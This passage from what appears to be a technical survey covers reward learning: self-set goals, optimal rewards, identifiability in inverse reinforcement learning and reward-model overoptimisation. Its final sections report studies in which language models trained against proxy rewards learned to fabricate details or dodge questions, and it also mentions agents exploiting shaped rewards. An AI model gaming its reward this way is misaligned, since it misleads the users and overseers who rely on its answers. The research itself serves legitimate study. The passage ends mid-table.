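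When Sayar and colleagues removed the Q-function, the proposed goals gathered in corners of the spiral maze, and the agent never solved it. Without r, the agent learned less well. They also tried basing the proposals only on the agent's last position in each attempt. This cut the computing time on the spiral from about 23 hours to 5, but the agent needed more steps, because the last position was sometimes further from the target than earlier ones. They expect r to work less well for high-dimensional goals such as images. In all these tests, a person chose the target, and the diffusion model generated only the goals in between.

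### Language models that set their own tasks

Language models can now write their own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model write short programming puzzles and then solve them, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. The model's reward for writing a puzzle is 1 minus its average success rate at solving it, or zero if it always or never succeeds. The reward is therefore 0.875 for a puzzle it solves in one of eight attempts and 0.125 for one it solves in seven of eight.

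This is again the criterion of intermediate difficulty, but it favours harder puzzles. The model needs no puzzles written by people, although it starts with what it learned from human text and code. The method also needs a program that can check the answers, so it doesn't extend easily to tasks such as writing a tactful letter.

### The optimal reward problem

The agents described so far choose what to practise. Singh and colleagues instead asked which reward an agent should have from the start to do well over its lifetime. They call this the **optimal reward problem**, which has two nested loops.

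In the inner loop, an inexperienced agent enters an environment and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise a reward r. In the outer loop, a computer scores the agent's whole history h with a fitness function F, averages the scores over many environments, and selects the reward with the highest average:

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

The agent learns only from r and never from F. *The pursuit of happiness*, which applies the same framework, calls F the objective reward and r the subjective reward.

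Singh and colleagues tested this on a grid of six by six cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one unit of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Among the 3,240 candidates, the best reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is nearly always hungry, because a meal lasts only one step, so the top row matters most. In that row, the penalty for thirst is 0.04, although the fitness measure does not include thirst. Every reward that outperformed the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agents were seldom thirsty but gained little fitness.

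A reward for eating is enough in principle, because an agent with unlimited time would discover that it has to drink first. But these agents lived for 75,000 steps, and the penalty for thirst saved them from discovering this slowly in every lifetime. Thirst prevents eating in every environment, and the search built that fact into the reward. The locations of food and water varied, so each agent still had to learn them.

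The drawback is the amount of computation. Running even one lifetime for each of the 3,240 candidates takes 243 million steps, and the computer has to repeat this for many environments and learning settings.

### Learning the reward by gradient

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* replaces the exhaustive search with a gradient. The reward is a neural network with parameters η, and the agent's policy has parameters θ. Because the agent's learning rule is differentiable, the method can calculate how a small change in η would change θ and, in turn, the agent's performance on the task.

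Suppose a robot chooses between left and right, and the task pays only for right. The probability of right is 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so the robot picks each direction half the time. With a learning rate of 4, one average policy-gradient update gives

θ = reward for right − reward for left

If the two learned rewards are equal, nothing changes. If the reward for right is 0.1 higher, the probability of right rises to 52.5 percent and the robot does better at the task, so the outer loop raises the reward for right. The real method traces this effect through several policy updates and uses a second network to estimate the return over the rest of the lifetime.

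The reward network also receives the agent's whole history, including earlier episodes. In one test, each lifetime had 200 episodes and a hidden target that stayed in the same place. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the target, then favoured going straight back to it. Two standard curiosity rewards kept encouraging exploration after the agent found the target.

In another test, the value of object A could be high or low, B was always bad, and C was always mildly good. The learned reward led agents to try A and C in the first few episodes, settle on the better one and avoid B. When agents had to fetch a key before opening any box, those trained on the task's own reward never learned to open one, while those trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy.

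In a fourth test, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalise the agent's current habit a few episodes before the swap, which made its choices more random and helped it adapt.

The learned reward could also train agents with reversed controls, agents with four extra diagonal moves, and agents that used a different learning algorithm. RL², which transfers a trained policy instead of a reward, did better than the learned reward under the original conditions but poorly with reversed controls. This supports Abbeel and Ng's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy.

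These learned rewards may not be new goals. The agent's policy retains no record of which objects it tried in earlier episodes, but the reward network does, so the network encodes an exploration strategy as well as a preference. The outer loop trained the whole network to raise the return on tasks whose rewards people had defined.

### A learned reward for a walking robot

Recent work applies the two loops to larger problems. In Eureka, GPT-4 rewrites the reward in the outer loop. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, criticise evolutionary searches that treat the reward as a black box, because these searches don't learn how the reward's structure affects performance. They make the outer loop differentiable instead.

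Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, used two loops to teach a humanoid to walk. Lu had also led an earlier paper on finding rewards automatically, *Discovery of the reward function for embodied reinforcement learning agents* (2025). In the humanoid system, the inner loop trains the walking policy on a learned reward, and the outer loop adjusts that reward to increase

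return under a hand-written reward − λ × disagreement with the hand-written reward

The hand-written reward is a weighted sum of terms for speed, balance, smoothness, safety and a natural gait. The second part compares the two rewards' advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. The learned reward can use information that the policy lacks, such as a map of the ground around the robot. The derivation of the outer gradient assumes a finite set of actions, but the robot sets 29 continuous joint positions, so it doesn't strictly cover this case.

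On four standard simulated tasks, agents trained on Lu and colleagues' learned reward improved faster and finished with higher returns than agents trained on the original rewards or on two other kinds of learned reward. A simulated humanoid robot could step forward after 1,000 training iterations, when one trained on the hand-written reward was still struggling to balance. The final policy also used about 12 percent less energy. They then ran it on a real Unitree G1 without further training, and the robot crossed unfamiliar ground without falling in 90 percent of trials. They attribute the remaining falls to hardware.

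A higher starting λ, which meant staying closer to the hand-written reward, helped the robot early in training but made little difference to its best score. With λ starting at 20, the robot scored 103.6 early in training and 123.6 at its best. With λ starting at 5, it scored 47.1 and 124.0.

Lu and colleagues' method evaluates each learned reward in an outer loop, which uses the hand-written reward to score the resulting walking. The method therefore found a better way to teach behaviour that the engineers had already described, although Lu and colleagues write that it enables a robot to "autonomously infer what to optimize".

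### The criterion moves up a level

Each of these methods replaces one human choice with another, more general one.

| Method | What the computer learns | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | Which goals to practise, and how to reach them | Progress as the criterion, and usually the goal space |
| Skill discovery | Skills, and a reward for each | Mutual information, the number of skills, and what the discriminator sees |
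| LEXA | A world model, goal images and how to reach them | Disagreement as the criterion, and the final image |
| DiCuRL | Intermediate goals | The final target, and the weights in the loss |
| Optimal rewards | A reward for the agent | The fitness function, the environments and the candidate rewards |
| Lu and colleagues' humanoid | A reward for walking | The hand-written reward, and λ |

A fitness function can be much simpler than a reward that guides every step, because it only has to rank finished lifetimes. The hungry agent's fitness took one line to state, and the search supplied the penalty for thirst. However, the search only found a way to achieve that fitness, so the designer still had to judge whether it was worth achieving. If the outer loop used the CoastRunners score as its fitness, it would select a reward that led the boat to learn to circle the lagoon sooner.

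Some researchers try to evolve reward functions without writing a fitness function. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), no central program ranks the agents. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent, learns from it during its life, and reproduces or dies according to its age and energy. Reward functions that lead to more offspring become more common. The designers still decide how much energy food provides and when an agent dies, and these rules determine which reward functions persist.

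*Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes the maximum occupancy principle, which reverses the usual relation between curiosity and reward. An agent that follows it tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible, and food is valuable only because a dead agent has no more choices. This criterion, too, was proposed by a person, and it has two weights to set, one for variety in actions and one for variety in states.

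Whether an agent counts as autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals, can depend on where we draw its boundary. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, includes a mechanism that chooses how to weigh curiosity against the game score in each episode. Its developers didn't describe this as choosing goals, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the mechanism as part of the agent.

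Evaluating these agents still requires human choices, because an agent that invents its own goals has no fixed task to score. Researchers instead measure how much of the world it has explored, or test it on goals they consider relevant. Colas and colleagues accept that this is partly subjective, because the aim is to build agents whose behaviour people find interesting.

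## Whether behaviour determines a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning, denoising methods and comparisons of two diffusion models all infer a goal from recorded behaviour. They can succeed only if the behaviour determines the goal. A goal function is **identifiable** if, given unlimited data, it is the only one that fits. For most kinds of data, several goal functions fit equally well. Whether this matters depends on how the inferred function will be used.

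### An expert who never errs

In the easiest case, the expert always acts optimally and we have watched long enough to know its policy exactly. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that fit such a policy. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the designers, not the data.

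Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious family of equivalent rewards while studying **reward shaping**, which means adding rewards to speed up learning. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on their paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how added rewards can go wrong, using the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each step along the row costs 1, and the last step, into the goal, earns 100. If an engineer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still costs 1, so the bicycle can go forward and back forever, gaining 1 each time. In a similar 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist got a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

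The solution is to subtract 3 for each step back as well. Going forward and back then costs 2, just as it did originally. In general, the engineer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its **potential**, and adds to each step

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Along a trajectory of H steps, the potentials in the middle cancel:

new return = old return − Φ(first state) + γᴴ Φ(last state)

The agent can't change its first state. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The converse, restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also holds. Without further assumptions about the environment or the reward, only potential-based added rewards are sure to preserve the optimal policies,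 apart from rescaling.

This is useful to engineers but a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward. For example, suppose a corridor has two cells, A and B, followed by an exit. The true reward is 1 for entering the exit, and γ is 0.9. Let each state's potential be its value: 0.9 at A, 1 at B and 0 at the exit.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 |
| B to the exit | 1 | 0 |
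| B back to A | 0 | −0.19 |
| Bumping into a wall at A | 0 | −0.09 |

The true reward gives a robot points for reaching the exit, while the shaped reward only subtracts points for wasted steps. An optimal robot walks straight out under either reward, so we cannot tell from recordings of its behaviour which one it had.

### The offset that denoising leaves

Because a diffusion policy reveals only slopes, the recovered Q-function has an unknown offset b(s) in each state:

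Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + b(s)

The soft value shifts by the same amount, so V̂(s) = V(s) + b(s). Substituting both into LFIRL's reward formula, Q(s, a) − γV(next state), gives

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + b(s) − γ × (average b of the next state)

This is shaping with Φ = −b. If a method includes the offset in both terms, b does not change the optimal policy.

In the earlier example of LFIRL, uncorrected Q-values of 2 and 5 in this corridor gave rewards of −2.5 and 5 instead of 0 and 1. The offsets were 1.1 at A and 4 at B. These rewards do no harm, although they look wrong. Walking to the exit earns −2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 2. Bumping into the wall at A earns 0.11 each time, which is more than −2.5, but doing it forever earns only 1.1. Leaving is therefore better by 0.9, the same margin as under the true reward.

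*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* warns that an offset added to the reward on its own, with nothing subtracted for the next state, may alter the optimal policy. Suppose the robot gets an extra 1.1 for every step it takes in A and an extra 4 for every step in B. It can then earn 40 by bumping into a wall at B forever, but only 5 by leaving from B. EnergyFlow's centring removes this kind of offset.

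In theory, LFIRL could ignore b(s) because it carries the offset through both terms. Yet Chen and colleagues got worse results when they left out the correction. There are several likely reasons.

One complication is that tasks end. Suppose the network's offset at the exit is 10. The last step then earns 1 + 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −4, and walking out from A earns −6.1 in total. If the task continued, the robot would make up the loss by waiting at the exit for a reward of 1 per step. But training programs usually stop the episode there, so the robot learns to stay at A. The standard remedy is to require the offset, or potential, to be zero at every final state, and LFIRL's rule for finished tasks has this effect.

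Time limits cause similar trouble. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state depends on the policy, so the term γᴴ Φ(last state) favours some policies over others. After 20 steps, this term is 12 percent of the last state's potential if γ is 0.9, and 82 percent if γ is 0.99.

Approximation errors matter too, because the offsets have to cancel between two separate estimates. If the offset at B were 400 instead of 4, an error of 1 percent in B's value would change the reward for entering B by 3.6, which is more than the exit is worth. Chen and colleagues also clip extreme rewards to stabilise training. With a limit of 1, the corridor's −2.5 and 5 would become −1 and 1. Walking out would then earn −0.1, and bumping into the wall at A would still earn 1.1. Smaller offsets reduce all these errors, which is probably why the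 correction helps.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the complete set of rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy π, meaning one that is optimal with the bonus for randomness:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

The function v can be any function. The open five-by-five maze has 25 cells and four actions, so there are 100 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each cell add up to one, so the policy supplies only 75 independent numbers. This leaves 25 unknowns, one per cell, however long we watch the agent. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to much more general states and actions, including the continuous ones that robots use.

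In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what other kinds of data cannot determine about an agent's goal function, even in unlimited supply.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| An optimal expert's policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A soft-optimal expert's policy | Shaping, and redistribution among next states |
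| The exact return of every complete run | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least the scale of the reward, and rewards for impossible steps |

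We can learn more from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones. If people always choose the better clip, we learn only the order of the clips, but if they sometimes choose the worse one, how often they do so also shows the size of the gap between the clips' returns. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, a 73 percent preference means a gap of about 1. The order alone may not be enough to choose an action when outcomes are uncertain. Returns of 3, 1 and 0 have the same order as returns of 1.5, 1 and 0, but a coin toss between the best and the worst has a higher expected return than the middle outcome only in the first case.

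The benefit of noise depends on people making exactly the kind of errors the model assumes. The result also relies on comparisons between clips of different lengths. If all clips are equally long, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison, even though it can determine whether an agent tries to end an episode early.

A reward that depends on the next state can be redistributed among the possible next states without changing its average. Suppose a door opens half the time when pushed. One reward gives 1 if it opens and 0 if it stays shut, and another gives −9 if it opens and 10 if it stays shut. Both average 0.5 per push, so an expert would behave identically under them. If somebody then repairs the door so that it always opens, a push earns 1 under the first reward and −9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Wherever a new environment's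 transition probabilities differ from the old ones, we can choose any average and find a reward that produces it there and still fits the old behaviour.

A designer can avoid this by letting the reward depend only on the state and action, but shaping still causes trouble. In the corridor, the penalty of 2.5 for the step from A is offset only by the reward of 5 that follows at B. If the same step leads somewhere else in a new building, the robot gets the penalty without the reward.

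Almost all of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants an optimal policy in an unchanged environment. The exception in Skalse and colleagues' analysis is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons, for the reason the coin toss illustrates.

### Watching the same goal in different circumstances

We can't separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows by observing one policy in one environment, though observing a second set of circumstances sometimes lets us. Suppose a person at a junction can turn left or right. Turning right ends the task without reward. Turning left may be pleasant in itself, with a reward of l, and leads to a room where a final step earns v. At a temperature of 1, the log odds of turning left are l + γv.

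A person with discount factor γ = 0.9 turns left 86 percent of the time, so the log odds of turning left are 1.8. The turn could be worth 1.8 and the room nothing, or the turn could be worth nothing and the room 2. A second person has the same reward but cares less about the future, with γ = 0.5, and turns left 73 percent of the time, so the log odds are 1.0. If the turn is worth u and the room v, then u + 0.9v = 1.8 for the first person and u + 0.5v = 1.0 for the second. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4v = 0.8, so the room is worth 2 and the turn is worth nothing.

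Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two soft-optimal agents have the same reward but sufficiently different discount factors or environments, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. For the maze, this gives 100 equations in only 50 unknowns, which are the values of each cell to each agent. The equations must also differ enough from one another, because observing a person in a second environment adds little information if their actions have much the same effects there as in the first.

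Cao and colleagues caution that the answer is unstable when the circumstances are nearly identical. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the log odds in the example differ by only 0.02. An error of 0.02 in that difference would change the estimated value of the room from 2 to 0 or 4. Even with 20,000 observed choices, each person's log odds would be uncertain by about 0.02.

A known deadline can replace the second person. Somebody with one step left cares only about that step's reward and any final reward, while somebody with more time also cares about where the step leads. If the reward stays the same throughout, comparing early and late behaviour can separate a step's reward from the value of where it leads. In an open maze, a deadline of nine steps is enough in principle, because every cell is within eight steps of the start and a person can stay put by bumping into a wall. But we would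 need many recordings to learn how the policy changes as the deadline approaches.

### Fixing the reward by assumption

If only one environment is available, a designer can add an assumption that selects one reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops a method for a broad class of such assumptions. The simplest is an **anchor action**, whose reward the designer knows in every state. In the corridor, suppose we know that bumping into a wall earns nothing. The uncorrected reward for bumping is 0.11 at A and 0.4 at B. An offset b adds b − 0.9b, or 0.1b, to this reward, so the offsets must be 1.1 at A and 4 at B. Removing them gives the true rewards of 0 and 1.

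Other assumptions concern the form of the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity (few rewards differ from zero) and a related assumption about rank. For rewards that depend only on the state, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition for identifying the reward up to a constant. The condition is that only a constant potential produces a shaping term that is the same for every action. The open maze meets this condition because different moves lead to different cells.

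*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses least squares to pick one of the rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour. Researchers with the same data then have the same target to estimate, but that target may not be the expert's actual reward. An anchor action is more informative, provided someone knows its reward.

### When the expert may be irrational

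All these results assume that we know how the expert turns a goal into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward R and a **planner** p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

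Suppose somebody walks straight to the maze exit. At least three explanations fit:

- The person wants to reach the exit and plans well.
- The person wants to avoid the exit and always chooses the worst action for that purpose.
- The person has no goal and follows a fixed rule about where to step.

The second explanation reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every maze, so observing a second environment does not help tell them apart. A robot acting on the person's behalf could incur a large loss, because for any policy it adopts, some reward compatible with the behaviour gives that policy at least half the largest loss that any policy could have.

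Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Given any planner and reward, one short instruction produces the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than a program for the policy itself.
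2. The rule-follower consists of that program and a reward of zero, so it is close to the shortest possible explanation.
3. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward takes very little code, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer than the rule-follower, because it has to specify every bias. It would have to say, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

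The first three steps hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support with evidence about how complicated human judgements of rationality are. Even if it is false, the third step means that simplicity does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. They also considered counting the program's running time, or requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but neither change solves the problem.

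### Three replies

One reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann favour, is to make assumptions about people. They observe that people routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond observation. Even the modest assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the explanation that a person is trying to avoid the exit and always failing. It wouldn't settle finer questions, such as whether somebody who keeps postponing a task really wants to do it. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, between individuals and with the order of the questions, so somebody has to choose whose judgement to use.

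Another reply is to use evidence from inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, though the two goals are opposites. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether she calls when her chance of winning is high or when it is low. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents that chance, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a labelled program.

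Comparisons have the same problem as demonstrations. Somebody who always picks whichever of two clips they like less gives the same answers as an honest person with the opposite preferences. The Bradley-Terry model rules out the first case only by assuming that people are more likely to pick the clip they prefer.

The last reply is to learn people's biases along with their goals. For instance, researchers could watch people do tasks whose goals are known, learn what mistakes they make, and use that knowledge to interpret their behaviour in other tasks. This works only if people make similar mistakes in both settings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the biases and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

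### Small errors in the assumed rationality

Most methods assume people are optimal apart from random mistakes. Systematic mistakes don't average out the way random ones tend to. Suppose a person dislikes mud but takes a muddy route nine times out of ten because they don't know that a nearby path is clean. A method that assumes random mistakes at a temperature of 1 would estimate that the muddy route is worth 2.2 more than the clean one. More recordings would reduce the uncertainty of this estimate without correcting it.

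An early analysis, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), examines which departures from the assumed model leave the inferred reward essentially correct, but it classifies the inferred reward only as equivalent to the true one or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the error is.

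To compare two rewards, Skalse and Abate remove differences due to shaping and redistribution, rescale both rewards to the same size, and then measure the distance between them. The result is between 0 and 1, and it is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards would be misleading, because multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers a lot but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs would also count as close, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. By Skalse and Abate's measure, very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

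In the corridor, this can happen with the discount factor, one of the parameters they examine. Suppose the expert's true γ is 0.9, the method assumes 0.91, and its offset is 400 at B and zero at A and the exit. Under the assumed γ, the recovered reward still reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly. Under the true γ, the offsets no longer cancel. Walking out from A earns about −3.1 and staying there about −0.1, so an agent trained on this reward would never leave, although the expert does.

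This is a worst case, and a method that kept its offsets small would avoid it. More realistic models of people can also reduce the error. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues confirmed experimentally in 2021 that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the reward, but also found that the errors shrink as the model improves. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as people's tendency to discount the near future especially steeply. Since no such model will ever be exactly right, it is useful to ask how accurate one has to be for a given purpose.

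### A unique reward or a usable one

An engineer who wants a robot to repeat a task in the same place doesn't need the expert's true reward. If the expert is soft-optimal, every reward compatible with its behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. If the expert isn't, the engineer can still train the robot and check whether it does the task. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a player who responds to another player's strategy. It notes that one fixed pair of strategies cannot reveal a reward with d unknown weights if the responding player has d actions or fewer. It therefore explicitly aims only for a reward that leads to approximately the same responses, whatever the true weights are.

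A robot that has to work in other buildings needs more information about the reward, but the demonstrations don't always have to identify a unique one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can guarantee that the inferred reward transfers, even if it isn't fully identified. The practical test is to collect demonstrations in several buildings, train the robot on the inferred reward in another, and see whether it behaves as intended there. The buildings used for demonstrations should differ in the features that are likely to change, such as which doors open reliably.

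The requirements are strictest for someone who wants to know what a person values. Economists need to know this to predict how people will respond to a new policy, since, as Cao and colleagues point out, such predictions require the specific rewards people face. Developers need to know it if they want an assistant to pursue a user's aims by means the user never tried. Both groups need a reward that is unique up to harmless changes and an adequate account of the person's mistakes. Observing the person in varied circumstances can identify such a reward if the model of behaviour is known. The account of mistakes depends partly on assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and further observation of the same person can't test all of them.

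## Whether a learned goal function survives optimisation and new conditions

A learned goal function can fit every recording and still lead an agent to do the wrong thing. Developers fit the function to recorded behaviour, but an agent that maximises it looks for whatever behaviour scores highest, even if nobody recorded it. The agent may also have to work in a building that has changed since the recordings were made.

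### Likelihood mistaken for success

Suppose an expert has to wait for a door to open. In each run of ten steps, the expert spends eight at the door, one in the passage behind it and one at the goal. A developer uses the log of these frequencies as the reward, so each step at the door earns log 0.8, or −0.22, and each step in the passage or at the goal earns log 0.1, or −2.30. The table gives the total over ten steps for three kinds of behaviour. The third is possible only if the door is already open.

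| Behaviour | Log frequency | Log frequency minus log of the agent's own frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert | −6.4 | 0 |
| Stay at the door throughout | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Go straight to the goal and stay there | −23.0 | −19.8 |

When the reward is log frequency, the best of these behaviours is to stay at the door and never reach the goal. Stepping back and forth under NEAR's reward is a similar failure, and the stalled training on EnergyFlow's raw energy may be another.

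The last column shows a repair. If p(s) is the share of time the expert spends in state s and d(s) is the agent's own share, the reward becomes log p(s) − log d(s). Its average over the agent's steps is

Σ d(s) [log p(s) − log d(s)] = −KL(d ‖ p)

This is the negative Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. It is zero if the agent divides its time exactly as the expert does, and negative otherwise, so copying the expert is now best.

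However, the repaired reward scores the agent on how closely it imitates the expert. If somebody leaves the door open, an agent that walks straight through reaches the goal eight steps sooner than the expert did but receives a reward of −19.8. The reward also changes with the agent's behaviour, as GAIL's does, so another robot can't reuse it.

### Low error without low regret

Developers usually test a learned reward by its average error on data like the training data. But a low error does not guarantee that the agent will have low **regret**, which is the measure that matters: the return the agent loses by following its own policy instead of the best one.

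For example, suppose a learned reward for the maze is correct except that bumping into one wall earns 10 instead of 0. If that action makes up one in 10,000 recorded steps, the average error is only 0.001. But an agent that discovers this reward will bump into the wall forever and never reach the exit. If the action were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would fall to 0.0001 and the agent would behave just as badly. For any error limit above zero, the action could be rare enough in the recordings for this reward to meet the limit.

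The agent's regret can be bounded if the recordings contain all 100 combinations of cell and action equally often. If the average error is ε, the error for any one combination is at most 100ε. With γ = 0.9, errors along a trajectory add up to at most ten times that, or 1,000ε. The agent may overrate its own policy and underrate the best policy by up to this much each, so its regret is at most 2,000ε. The best possible return from the start is 0.48, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is below about 0.00024. The bound grows with the number of combinations, and real tasks have far more than 100.

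### Pushing on a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly optimisation makes a learned reward unreliable. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its output the gold reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the comparisons. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

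They measured how far the language model had moved as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Two formulas describe the gold reward R:

- Best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy rates highest: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000.

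Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy does not explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves of equal width, the gold reward would keep rising, on average by half as much as the proxy.

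Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that, like DPO, train directly on preferences. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results for these methods too.

How far it is safe to go depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

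gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing K further cannot raise the limit. The logarithm grows so slowly that, if p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38 percent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance.

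### Two equally accurate rewards, two different faults

In more recent experiments, the gold reward levelled off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Llama models, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. By the end of training, between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, though the gold reward had hardly declined.

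The researchers used two proxy reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, each 79.8 percent accurate on held-out comparisons. They then tested the trained models with questions about invented studies, laws and towns, and with ordinary factual questions.

| Language model | Reward model used in training | Made up details about invented things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
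| Qwen | None | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen-based reward favoured confident details, so the language models trained on it learned to invent them. The Llama-based reward favoured signs of diligence, so the models trained on it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal either fault. The gold reward here was the average of two other reward models, though language models from an unrelated family agreed with it on about 86 percent of comparisons.

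### Robots that plan with a learned reward

A robot can overoptimise without further training by searching harder for a plan. Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured this in *Goodhart in the Planner*. Their planner starts from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it makes 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan, rates them with a reward learned from comparisons, and carries out the first action of their weighted average. The weights are nearly equal in a gentle search, while a hard search puts nearly all the weight on the highest-rated plans.

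The table gives the true return on two simulated tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate. The synthetic labels come from the true reward, with some random errors added, and one of the researchers supplied the human labels.

| | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
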